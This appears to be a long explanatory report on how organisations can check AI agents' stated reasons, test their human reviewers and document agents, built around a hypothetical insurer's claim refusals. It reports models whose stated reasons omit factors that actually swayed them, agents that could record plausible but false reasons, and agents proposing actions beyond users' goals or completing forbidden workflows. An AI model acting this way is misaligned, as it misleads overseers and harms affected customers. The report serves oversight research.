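*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that visible reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, though that comparison used only one type of hint and one set of questions. However, Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that a model may keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on its answer. Visible reasoning may therefore be more informative for a long calculation than for a judgment the model makes early, such as whether a week in hospital excuses a late report.

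Hints are artificial, and a claims file rarely contains a suggested answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden factors in decisions closer to those organisations make. Seven models from 2025 decided job, loan and university applications. Software proposed factors that might matter and, for each one, made two versions of each application that differed only in that factor. The software flagged a factor if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

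In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, the model rejected one application, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Each explanation would look sensible to someone who saw only that application.

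The hidden effects on hiring decisions were also small, at about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the gender and race effects favoured women and Black candidates. For about a third of the factors flagged across the three tasks, the 95% interval for the effect included zero, so some may be false alarms. But even a small effect can influence many decisions when an agent handles 50,000 claims a year, and nobody would find it by reading the agent's reasons one claim at a time.

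### Feature attribution

Feature attribution, an older way to explain a model's decision, gives each input a number for its contribution to the result. An insurer might learn, for instance, that the reporting delay contributed 60% and the claim amount 40%. These numbers can change with the attribution method, even though they look objective.

Suppose a system refuses a claim only if the customer reported late and had no good excuse. The refused customer meets both conditions. At least three reasonable calculations are possible:

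- Start with the refused claim and change one fact. Either change reverses the decision, so each fact scores 1.
- Start with a claim that meets neither condition and add one fact. Neither changes the decision, so each fact scores 0.
- Average the effect of each fact over every order of adding them. Each fact scores 0.5, which is its Shapley value, the basis of a popular method called SHAP.

The rule and the claim are the same each time, so none of the scores is a simple fact about what caused the refusal. Some methods also vary from run to run. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to randomly altered copies of a case, so it can rank the same facts differently on two runs. An agent adds another difficulty because it decides over several steps. Scores for the words in its last message to the model can't show that it failed to open the hospital letter earlier.

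Attribution can still help the insurer decide where to look. If postcode scores highly across hundreds of refusals, the insurer should investigate. But if it wants to quote a score to a customer, it should at least fix the method in advance and check that the score remains stable.

### Reasons tied to a rule and to facts

Some reasons are useful even if nobody trusts the agent that gave them, because people can check them. Suppose the insurer writes: "The policy requires customers to report a theft within 30 days. The theft took place on 1 March and you reported it on 4 April, which is 34 days later." The customer can check the rule against the policy and the dates against their own records, then count the days. If the insurer writes only that the claim "did not meet our reporting requirements", the customer has little to check.

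This justification doesn't show what caused the refusal, but it would answer most complaints about the merits of the claim and expose a wrong date.

Reasons about judgment are harder to check, but they can still be specific. A customer who is told "The hospital discharged you on day 12, and you had 18 days left to report the theft" can reply that they were too ill to do so, while "We did not accept your excuse" gives them nothing to discuss. With a specific reason, a reviewer could also disagree with the agent without having to work out how it reached its conclusion.

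### Counterfactuals tested by rerunning the case

A counterfactual explanation states how a different fact would have changed the result, as in "had the receipt been dated, the claim would have been paid". The insurer can test this by adding a date to a copy of the receipt, changing nothing else, and running the claim again. The rerun should take place in a new session because, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out, the earlier answer could influence the new one. The insurer also needs to run both versions more than once, since an agent may decide the same claim differently by chance.

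Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used such tests to investigate unexpected behaviour by several models. In one case, the model Gemma misread a line of code and stated in 26 of 30 answers that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The investigators suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

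A complete investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2, so the insurer could investigate all 5,000 of its yearly refusals for $5,000 to $10,000. An agent that takes many steps would cost more to rerun.

The test is important because models often propose counterfactuals that don't change their answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to classify a text, then to edit it just enough to change their own answer. The researchers gave each edited text back to the same model to see whether the answer changed. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size. These were older models on simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, so the success rates may not apply to current agents.

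In one condition of that experiment, the researchers asked the models to identify the main reasons for their answer before editing the text. The edits then more closely matched the evidence that people considered relevant, but they were less likely to change the model's answer. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt made the explanations look better without making them more faithful.

Inspecting a model's internal activity has not yet replaced rerunning the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave a second model three tools that read the first model's internal activity, and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the first model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than those it made from the conversation alone. Most of the researchers work for Anthropic, which develops tools of this kind, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

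A successful rerun has limits too. Adding a date to the receipt may also show that the customer bought the laptop before the policy began, in which case the missing date may not have been the real issue. If the supplier has updated the model, the rerun tests a different agent. The agent might also have paid the claim if the customer had lived elsewhere. An insurer that reports only that the agent would have paid with a dated receipt hides this fault, even though its statement is true. It should therefore also change facts that ought to make no difference, such as name and postcode, and keep the results whether or not they are favourable.

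### Structured records of reasons

Reruns take place after the decision, whereas *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes that agents record their reasons as they work, in a fixed format called an Agent Execution Record. At each step, the agent writes down why it chose an action, what it concluded from the result and how that conclusion changed its plan. Its final verdict lists the supporting evidence.

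They argue that a log of actions can't reliably supply this information later. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure might check a component because it checks every component in order, or because an error message pointed to that one. The log could be identical in both cases.

The agent writes its own reasons, so Vispute and Kadam add three separate recorders for tool calls, typed commands and changes to files. The agent can read these recordings but can't alter them. After the run, software compares them with the agent's record and scores how well they match. The comparison can reveal that an agent reported searching for data in Montreal when its tool call specified Ashburn. In the same way, the insurer could catch an agent that recorded "hospital letter considered" without opening the letter.

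The comparison can't catch a false reason that fits the actions. An agent could open the letter, ignore it, refuse the claim because of the postcode, but record that the illness was too short. Every tool call would still match the record. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this, and warn that an agent may produce reasons that sound plausible but mean little. A high score shows that the actions in the record are accurate, so an organisation shouldn't present it as evidence that the reasons are true. The authors have tried the format on one agent but have not yet published a full evaluation.

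### Doctors and judges also report their own reasons

Vispute and Kadam defend agents' self-reported reasons by comparing them to doctors' case notes and judges' opinions, which are also self-reported but which medicine and law still rely on. They don't test the comparison, but it is somewhat persuasive. People also give reasons that differ from what led to their decisions, and a written reason at least gives a reviewer something to examine.

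However, neither medicine nor law relies on stated reasons alone. A hospital investigating a medication error can compare the doctor's note with laboratory results, pharmacy records and the nurses' notes. An appeal court reads a judge's reasons alongside the evidence and the law, and may overturn a decision that the evidence or the law doesn't support. It usually doesn't need to know what the judge was thinking, because it treats the reasons as a justification for the decision. The comparison supports using an agent's reasons in the same way if the organisation has independent records to check them against.

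The evidence doesn't support using agents' accounts to prove what caused a decision. If rejected applicants complain of discrimination, a manager's sincere explanation for each rejection won't settle the complaint, and a court may also want to know how the employer treated similar people. The experiment on loan applications made that kind of comparison and found an influence the models seldom mentioned.

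Unlike a doctor, who can also answer questions from memory, an agent may keep no memory of the run beyond what the organisation saved. So the organisation has good reason to check some of its agent's accounts before a customer complains.

An agent's reasons are easier to test than a person's in one respect. An insurer can give its agent the same claim thirty times, changing only the postcode. The same test would not work on a judge, because the judge would remember the case.

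## Experiments on people who review and approve agents' work

An insurer that doubts its agent's explanation for refusing a claim can ask an employee to check the claim and sign off the decision before the letter goes out. Many organisations depend on such checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites *MAP*, a study of 86 deployed systems, which found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

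A sign-off shows that someone had a chance to stop the refusal. It is better evidence that the refusal was right when reviewers catch more of the wrong ones, but the signature doesn't show how many they catch. Suppose 15 of every 100 refusals are wrong and reviewers never overturn a correct one. If they catch 80% of the wrong refusals, about 3% of the refusals they sign are still wrong, compared with about 11% if they catch 30%.

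Automation bias, or over-reliance on machines, is one reason to expect a low catch rate. Article 14 of the AI Act expects designers to help overseers resist this bias. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

### Checking a finished task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies at Microsoft Research that used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

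In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price for a young visitor and used an estimate, which only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

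The second study compared ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 65% of the wrong answers when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, compared with 39% when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps. The displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which doesn't rule out errors such as a misread price.

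For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's actions. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the rest. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

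| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

People caught errors faster with the new display but didn't catch more of them. The reported figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected no correct answers with the new display, compared with two with the old one. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with the new display, and a confident reviewer is probably less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

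These comparisons rest on only 13 caught errors and 11 missed ones for each display. The 95% interval for the gain in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no gain, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The results don't establish that better displays cause false confidence, but they are a good reason to count the errors that reviewers catch with a new tool before relying on the reviewers' confidence.

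### Approving actions in advance

Reviewers can also approve an agent's actions before they happen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

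One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | People | Average approval requests | Excessive actions stopped |
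|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The automated reviewer passed all seven excessive actions to a person, and people approved 46% of them. The standing rules had a similar result. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved by hand 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, yet they felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

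Some participants may have liked the idea of a lounge pass, especially since it cost them nothing, but that doesn't explain all the approvals. Before the simulation, people in the rules group had said the assistant should never take 56 of the actions it later asked them about, but they approved 24 of those. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. The gap between the rules and automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

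The descriptions in that experiment showed what each action would do, but approval is harder when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Tying the approval to that exact file and recipient would not help a reviewer who doesn't know what the file contains.

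The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this one. The user's instructions prohibited half of the requests. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the prohibited requests. When they could also see the exact action, the user's instructions and a full log, they approved 32.5%. Another display used the same facts but stated the consequence directly, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and volunteers approved 24.2%.

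The evidence that reviewers need the instructions and the history is fairly strong, but the benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the 95% interval for the effect of stating the consequence ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer approvals to 3.8 points more. The extra information also took time to read, and the median decision time was 39 seconds with the log, compared with 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

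All the statements of consequences in the experiment were correct. When Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that would have to produce them, it detected 89.2% of violations. A reviewer who relies on such statements could miss the rest.

Outside the laboratory, many people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, which spares users from answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An insurer whose staff have approved thousands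 of refusals in a row therefore shouldn't treat those approvals as evidence that the refusals were right.

### Which errors people notice

In the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures each, which an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

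Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules about which emissions count, they caught only 31%, even though the rules were on the screen. Similarly, an insurer's reviewer might notice that the agent had written 43 days instead of 34, but miss that it had misread the exception for customers with a good reason.

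Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. An insurer creates a similar incentive if its staff must write a justification to overturn the agent but can agree with one click. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove the difference.

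A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, although it was only £0.75. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, but fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about their attitudes. Beck and colleagues had no group that did the task without suggestions, so it isn't clear how many missed errors were due to automation bias. Some participants may not have understood the rules well enough to do the task alone.

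### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 other experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The Microsoft paper wrongly cites this review as showing that human-AI teams do worse than either people or AI alone.

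When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together outperformed either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference. Both had the same design, and the AI was equally accurate on each.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
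| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as happens in a sign-off.

Most of those systems were older than today's language models, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). AI agents carried out this review, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show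 that dividing the work caused the improvement.

Dividing the work between the agent and staff would make sense for the hypothetical insurer. In its tests, the agent was rarely wrong when it only had to count days, but it misjudged customers' excuses more than half the time. A claims handler who recounts the days will find few errors and may introduce some. Spending the same hours on excuses would probably prevent more wrong refusals, if staff judge excuses better than the agent does. The insurer would need to repeat the comparison when it changes models, because a better agent could reverse the result.

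### Trained staff with real responsibility

No participant in the approval experiments had to explain a mistake to a real customer or manager. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole field because most work is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. A trained claims handler knows the policy, has seen hundreds of similar claims and can ask a colleague, so may well catch more than 31% of errors that involve a rule. *AutoAnalysis* also found that people recruited through online work platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants.

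Other differences make reviewing easier in the laboratory than on the job. Half of the answers in the final Microsoft study were wrong, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. A handler may see one wrong refusal in a hundred, after months of correct ones and with a backlog of cases to clear. Sessions of an hour or less can't show how attention changes over months.

Expertise doesn't fully protect against automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. Employers may also overestimate how much human review takes place. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers told the UK regulator that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that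 often no human was meaningfully involved.

### Testing the reviewers

An insurer has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate because it can't infer that rate from these experiments or from the reviewers' job titles. Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that needs validation along with the rest of the system. They consider it effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. For example, a reviewer who sees only the agent's final recommendation may have no way to discover that the agent failed to retrieve a document.

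The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors in the work they check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites precedents in the United States. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester already knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review agents' activity at leading AI companies.

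The insurer could put 20 faulty refusals into its reviewers' queue over a month and block the letters from going out. If the reviewers caught 18, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 70% to 97%, so the insurer would need several months of results for a precise figure. The faults should include misjudged excuses as well as wrong dates, because reviewers could catch every wrong date and still miss the harder errors. The insurer also has to count how many correct refusals the reviewers overturn, since a reviewer who overturns every refusal will catch every planted error. Even a careful test probably overstates the catch rate, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

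*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes several other measures, including the override rate, the share of the agent's decisions that reviewers change. It recommends comparing this with the agent's known error rate. If 15% of refusals are wrong, a handler who reviews 300 should see about 45 wrong ones. A handler who overturns only 5 has upheld at least 40 of them. Overturning 45 would be more reassuring, but some of those refusals might have been correct.

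Time per case is easy to collect but less informative. A very short time can show that the reviewer didn't read the file. Longer times are weak evidence of a sound review, because participants in the emissions experiment averaged 55 seconds per figure whether or not they judged it correctly.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The insurer could do this for a sample of claims and compare the results with those from ordinary reviews. If handlers overturn far more refusals when they decide first, the agent's answer is probably influencing them in ordinary reviews. This would also supply the comparison that the emissions experiment lacked.

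A good catch rate shows only that the insurer's reviews generally work, so a dispute over the laptop would still depend on the record of that one review.

### Review as a chance to be heard

A critic could object that tests with planted errors measure only whether a reviewer catches mistakes, and not whether the customer received a respectful hearing. Customers may reasonably want a human to consider their case even if the agent is more accurate, because a person can listen, make an exception and take responsibility for the result.

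The objection is a good reason to keep a human route of appeal even where review doesn't improve accuracy. It is a weaker defence of routine sign-offs, because the customer never meets the person who signs and can't tell them anything. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* page describes a hiring manager who carefully weighs a successful candidate's application but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. Only the first candidate has had meaningful human involvement. A reviewer can't take real responsibility for a decision they didn't understand or couldn't have changed, so a careless sign-off also fails by the critic's own standard.

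An appeal can also improve accuracy by adding new evidence, an effect that most of these experiments didn't test. Their participants usually judged the material that the agent had already used, whereas a customer who appeals can supply a hospital letter that the agent never saw. With that letter, even a reviewer who is normally less accurate than the agent might make a better decision. The insurer can measure how often appellants reach someone who can reopen the claim, how often new evidence changes the result and how long appeals take. But appeals help only the customers who make them, so the insurer still has to look for wrong refusals among those who don't appeal.

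## What organisations document about their agents

Even if an insurer's reviewers catch most errors, a customer can ask who authorised the agent to refuse claims, and within what limits. The insurer has to answer from documents that it or its supplier wrote before the complaint.

| Document | What it contains | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every AI system in use, the data it receives and the decisions it affects | Which system decided, and on what kind of data? |
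| Approval | Who allowed this use, on what conditions, and the legal and risk assessment behind it | By whose authority? |
| Decision register | The decisions each agent may take, its limits and the person who owns them | Under what rule, and by whose authority? |
| Model or system card | The developer's account of intended use, test results and known weaknesses | Which system decided, and was it suitable? |
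| Auditability Card (proposed) | What the agent's software records and how it protects the record | Can anyone answer the other questions? |
| Change log | Each change to the model, instructions, tools or settings, with its date and approver | Which version decided? |

An investigator needs the log of the run to find out which dates the agent retrieved for the stolen laptop and why it refused the claim, because none of these documents shows either. The log should also include the number of the register entry the agent acted under.

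### A register of decisions

In *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, the consultant Coney writes that many investment firms have an AI policy that can't be used to answer questions about a specific decision. For example, a partner might forward a memo and ask whether anyone checked a figure that the model produced. The policy may repeatedly require human oversight without saying who should provide it or what they should check.

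Coney recommends a register of which AI systems can make decisions, who reviews and approves their outputs, and how the firm documents those decisions. For the hypothetical insurer, one entry might read:

| Field | Entry R-14, version 2, in force from 1 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agent | Claims agent, release 3.1 |
| Decision | Refuse a theft claim reported more than 30 days after the theft |
| Limits | Claims up to £1,000 where the customer has given no reason for the delay; all others go to a claims handler |
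| Owner | Priya Shah, head of theft claims |
| Approval | Claims director, 26 January 2026, after risk assessment RA-31 |
| Evidence to keep | Both dates and their sources, the policy wording, the tool call and the letter |
| Correction | The complaints team can reopen any refusal |
| Next review | After any change to the model, instructions or policy, and at least every six months |

If the laptop's owner mentioned the week in hospital, the agent had no authority to refuse the claim, even if a claims handler would also have refused it. A reviewer can establish this from the owner's message and the limits in the register, without deciding whether the excuse was good.

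The register shows what the agent was allowed to do, but the software it uses may permit more. If the claims system accepts refusals of any size from the agent, the £1,000 limit depends on the agent following its instructions. The insurer should therefore compare each register entry with the agent's permissions in the claims system.

### ISACA's five requirements

ISACA lists five things that an organisation needs before it can defend its use of AI:

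- a live inventory of what each system does, what data it uses and what decisions it affects;
- a documented legal and risk basis for each system, covering for instance the GDPR's limits on automated decisions and the UK's law on indirect discrimination;
- a sanctioned path, meaning an approval process that staff can realistically use, along with controls that the organisation has tested;
- a named owner who can explain why the organisation approved the system and on what conditions;
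- ongoing monitoring of whether the reasons for the approval still hold.

It suggests starting with the inventory, the owners and the legal basis, and including systems that nobody formally approved.

The requirement for a usable approval process belongs in a list about evidence because, if approval takes months, staff may use AI tools without it, and the organisation will then have no evidence about those tools. ISACA also warns that a bias test alone doesn't complete the legal and risk basis. A system can produce balanced outcomes overall and still rely on a factor that nobody would want to defend to the people affected.

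ISACA wants one person to own each system, because when a committee owns it, nobody may take responsibility. Listing an owner in a register achieves little if that person can't change anything, and COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) specifies that owners need the authority to make changes as well as responsibility for the results. COSO is a group of five accounting, finance and audit associations, and many companies base their internal controls on its general framework.

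### Evidence made at the time

According to ISACA, evidence is defensible only if it was created at the time, shows who was responsible, is complete and can be found when needed.

Organisations can safely recover some facts later. If the insurer archives every version of its policy, it can look up the wording that applied on the day of the refusal. But it can't recover what the claims director considered before approving entry R-14. If the director writes the risk assessment in May, after a customer complains about a refusal in April, the document may describe the risks accurately, but it isn't evidence that anyone had thought about them in January. Where the original is missing, the insurer should label the new document as a reconstruction and give the date it was actually written.

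EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* interprets COSO's guidance as setting a deadline for such evidence in accounting. On this reading, records of an AI-assisted judgment must exist within the reporting period in which the company relies on it, so an explanation written after the company closes its accounts would not count. This is a consultancy's interpretation, though someone who works for EY helped write the guidance. An insurer could set a similar deadline by blocking the refusal letter until the system has saved the evidence that the register requires.

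### Change logs

Suppose someone rewords the agent's instructions on 20 March, and the agent starts counting the 30 days from the theft instead of from the day the customer discovered it. A change log that records the date, the old and new wording, the reason and the approver shows which instruction applied to the laptop claim. If the new wording turns out to be wrong, the insurer can find every other customer whose claim the agent refused after 20 March.

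COSO recommends that instructions, data sources and the rules for transforming data each have a version history, an approval process and a plan for returning to the previous version. The people who configure an AI system should not be the ones who approve its outputs. In one of COSO's examples, an agent matches accounting records and posts a match automatically when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then check a sample of the agent's work.

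For uses with a significant impact, COSO also recommends an AI "bill of materials" with enough information to support an investigation. It might include the instructions, outputs, model version, settings and plug-ins.

The insurer's own log will not include changes its supplier makes without notice. COSO says organisations should reassess the risk before a significant change affects operations, and recognises that vendors may need to be obliged to notify them.

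How much to document depends partly on how heavily people rely on the AI. COSO distinguishes two cases in financial reporting. If a manager approves an entry after looking only at the AI's output, the company needs a record of the instructions, configuration and model version. If the manager repeats the matching on all the items or a sample, the company has independent evidence and may need less documentation. By the same reasoning, an insurer needs fuller records if its claims handlers approve refusals from the agent's summary than if they check the dates themselves.

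COSO acknowledges that documentation can become a burden and says the aim is "traceability, not paperwork". An insurer with one claims agent could keep the inventory, register and change log in a single spreadsheet, as long as it controls who can edit the file and keeps the old versions.

### Model cards and system cards

The insurer probably didn't build the model behind its agent, so it depends on the developer for a description. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a standard format for such descriptions, the model card, in 2019. According to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), a model card describes a model's intended use, its performance for different groups of people and its known limitations. System cards apply the same idea to the risks of putting a system into use.

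A card can help show whether the insurer chose its agent carefully. If the developer warns in the card that the model makes mistakes with dates, and the insurer never tested how its agent counts days, a customer's lawyer could use the card against the insurer. But the developer writes the same card for everyone who uses the model, so it can't include the insurer's 30-day rule or the limits on the insurer's agent.

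*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out a possible standard for documents of this kind. NIST published this draft, AI 300-1, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September for the next revision, which may be the last. NIST plans to submit a final version to a US committee that can propose it as an international standard. Any use of it would be voluntary.

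The draft covers datasets and models. Its basic template for a model has eight headings: identification, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only the first is compulsory, so a document that only identifies the model could conform. A more detailed default version also requires a short description, a document version number and, if the developer has set one, the date when it will stop supporting the model. The insurer could use that date to estimate how long it will be able to rerun a disputed claim on the same model. But organisations may use a less demanding version.

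Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to document their work continuously and to involve several people, because no single person knows every part of it. They also point out that more detailed documents are harder to keep up to date.

The draft leaves whole AI systems to future work. It defines a model as only its structure and learned numerical values, which excludes even the filters that check the model's output. NIST says that methods for documenting whole systems are less mature and that there is little research on which to base a standard. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the campaign group had asked for clearer guidance on systems when it commented on an earlier outline.

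NIST's caution is understandable, since a premature standard could entrench poor practice. But it means a supplier could follow AI 300-1 in full without documenting the laptop agent's instructions, tools, permissions or harness, any of which could have caused a wrong refusal.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose a card for agents that covers some of this missing information. Five of its six questions match their conditions for judging an agent's action. They filled in an example for Aegis, the program some of them developed to check an agent's tool calls before they run.

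| Question on the card | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with their full details, output, time and the decision to allow or block them |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not chains of delegation |
| Which policies can a computer check? | Rules that the operator sets, with the result stored beside each call |
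| Whom or what can it hold responsible? | The component that made the call, but only part of the chain behind it |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain |
| What happens if logs are missing? | It has no way to recover them and depends on outside evidence |

The example discloses that Aegis can't fully trace who delegated a task and can't replace a lost log, two weaknesses a buyer would want to know about. Asking any vendor the same six questions before signing a contract would cost an insurer almost nothing.

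The card shows what the software is meant to record, which may differ from what it recorded on a given day. The developer fills it in, and nothing in the format prevents exaggeration. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that disclosures about agents should be machine-checkable and scored by outsiders. Nian and colleagues suggest that agent frameworks generate part of the card automatically from their settings, which would make some exaggeration harder. They have not tested whether the card helps an auditor reach a correct verdict.

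### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Gaps were more common in the eight entries per agent that concern safety, such as testing, safeguards and known incidents, where 135 of 240 were empty (56%).

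Agents for business workflows, the kind an insurer might buy, had the least safety information. Their safety entries were 66% empty, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat assistants with tools.

Only four of the 30 agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Developers published capability scores for nine agents, often without any safety results. Makers of business platforms tended to offer security certificates instead. HubSpot, for instance, lists certificates and an outside security test for its Breeze agents, but doesn't give the test's method or results.

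The index contains public information and some corrections from developers, and Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behave. Only four developers sent substantive comments. An empty entry doesn't prove that a document doesn't exist, because a vendor may show its customers more under a confidentiality agreement. The index is also almost a year old, and developers may have published more since. But an insurer's customer or a journalist who wants to check the insurer's claims about its agent would have only the public documents.

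*Autonomous Research Agents* reports that the average score fell on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates the companies that develop large models. The companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. Those gaps matter less for the laptop claim than a missing model version would.

### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys offer a view of the organisations that use AI, which the agent index does not cover. For its 2026 AI Pulse Poll, ISACA (2026) collected answers from more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and new technology around the world. In the poll:

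- 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident;
- 36% said that people approve most AI-generated actions in advance, and 20% did not know how people oversee AI decisions;
- 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

News reports sometimes give the first figure as 59%, which is the European result, not the worldwide one. ISACA (2026) published the European results separately, based on 681 people who answered between 6 and 22 February. Both figures are correct, and the difference between them may be due to chance, since even a perfectly random sample of 681 people would have a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points.

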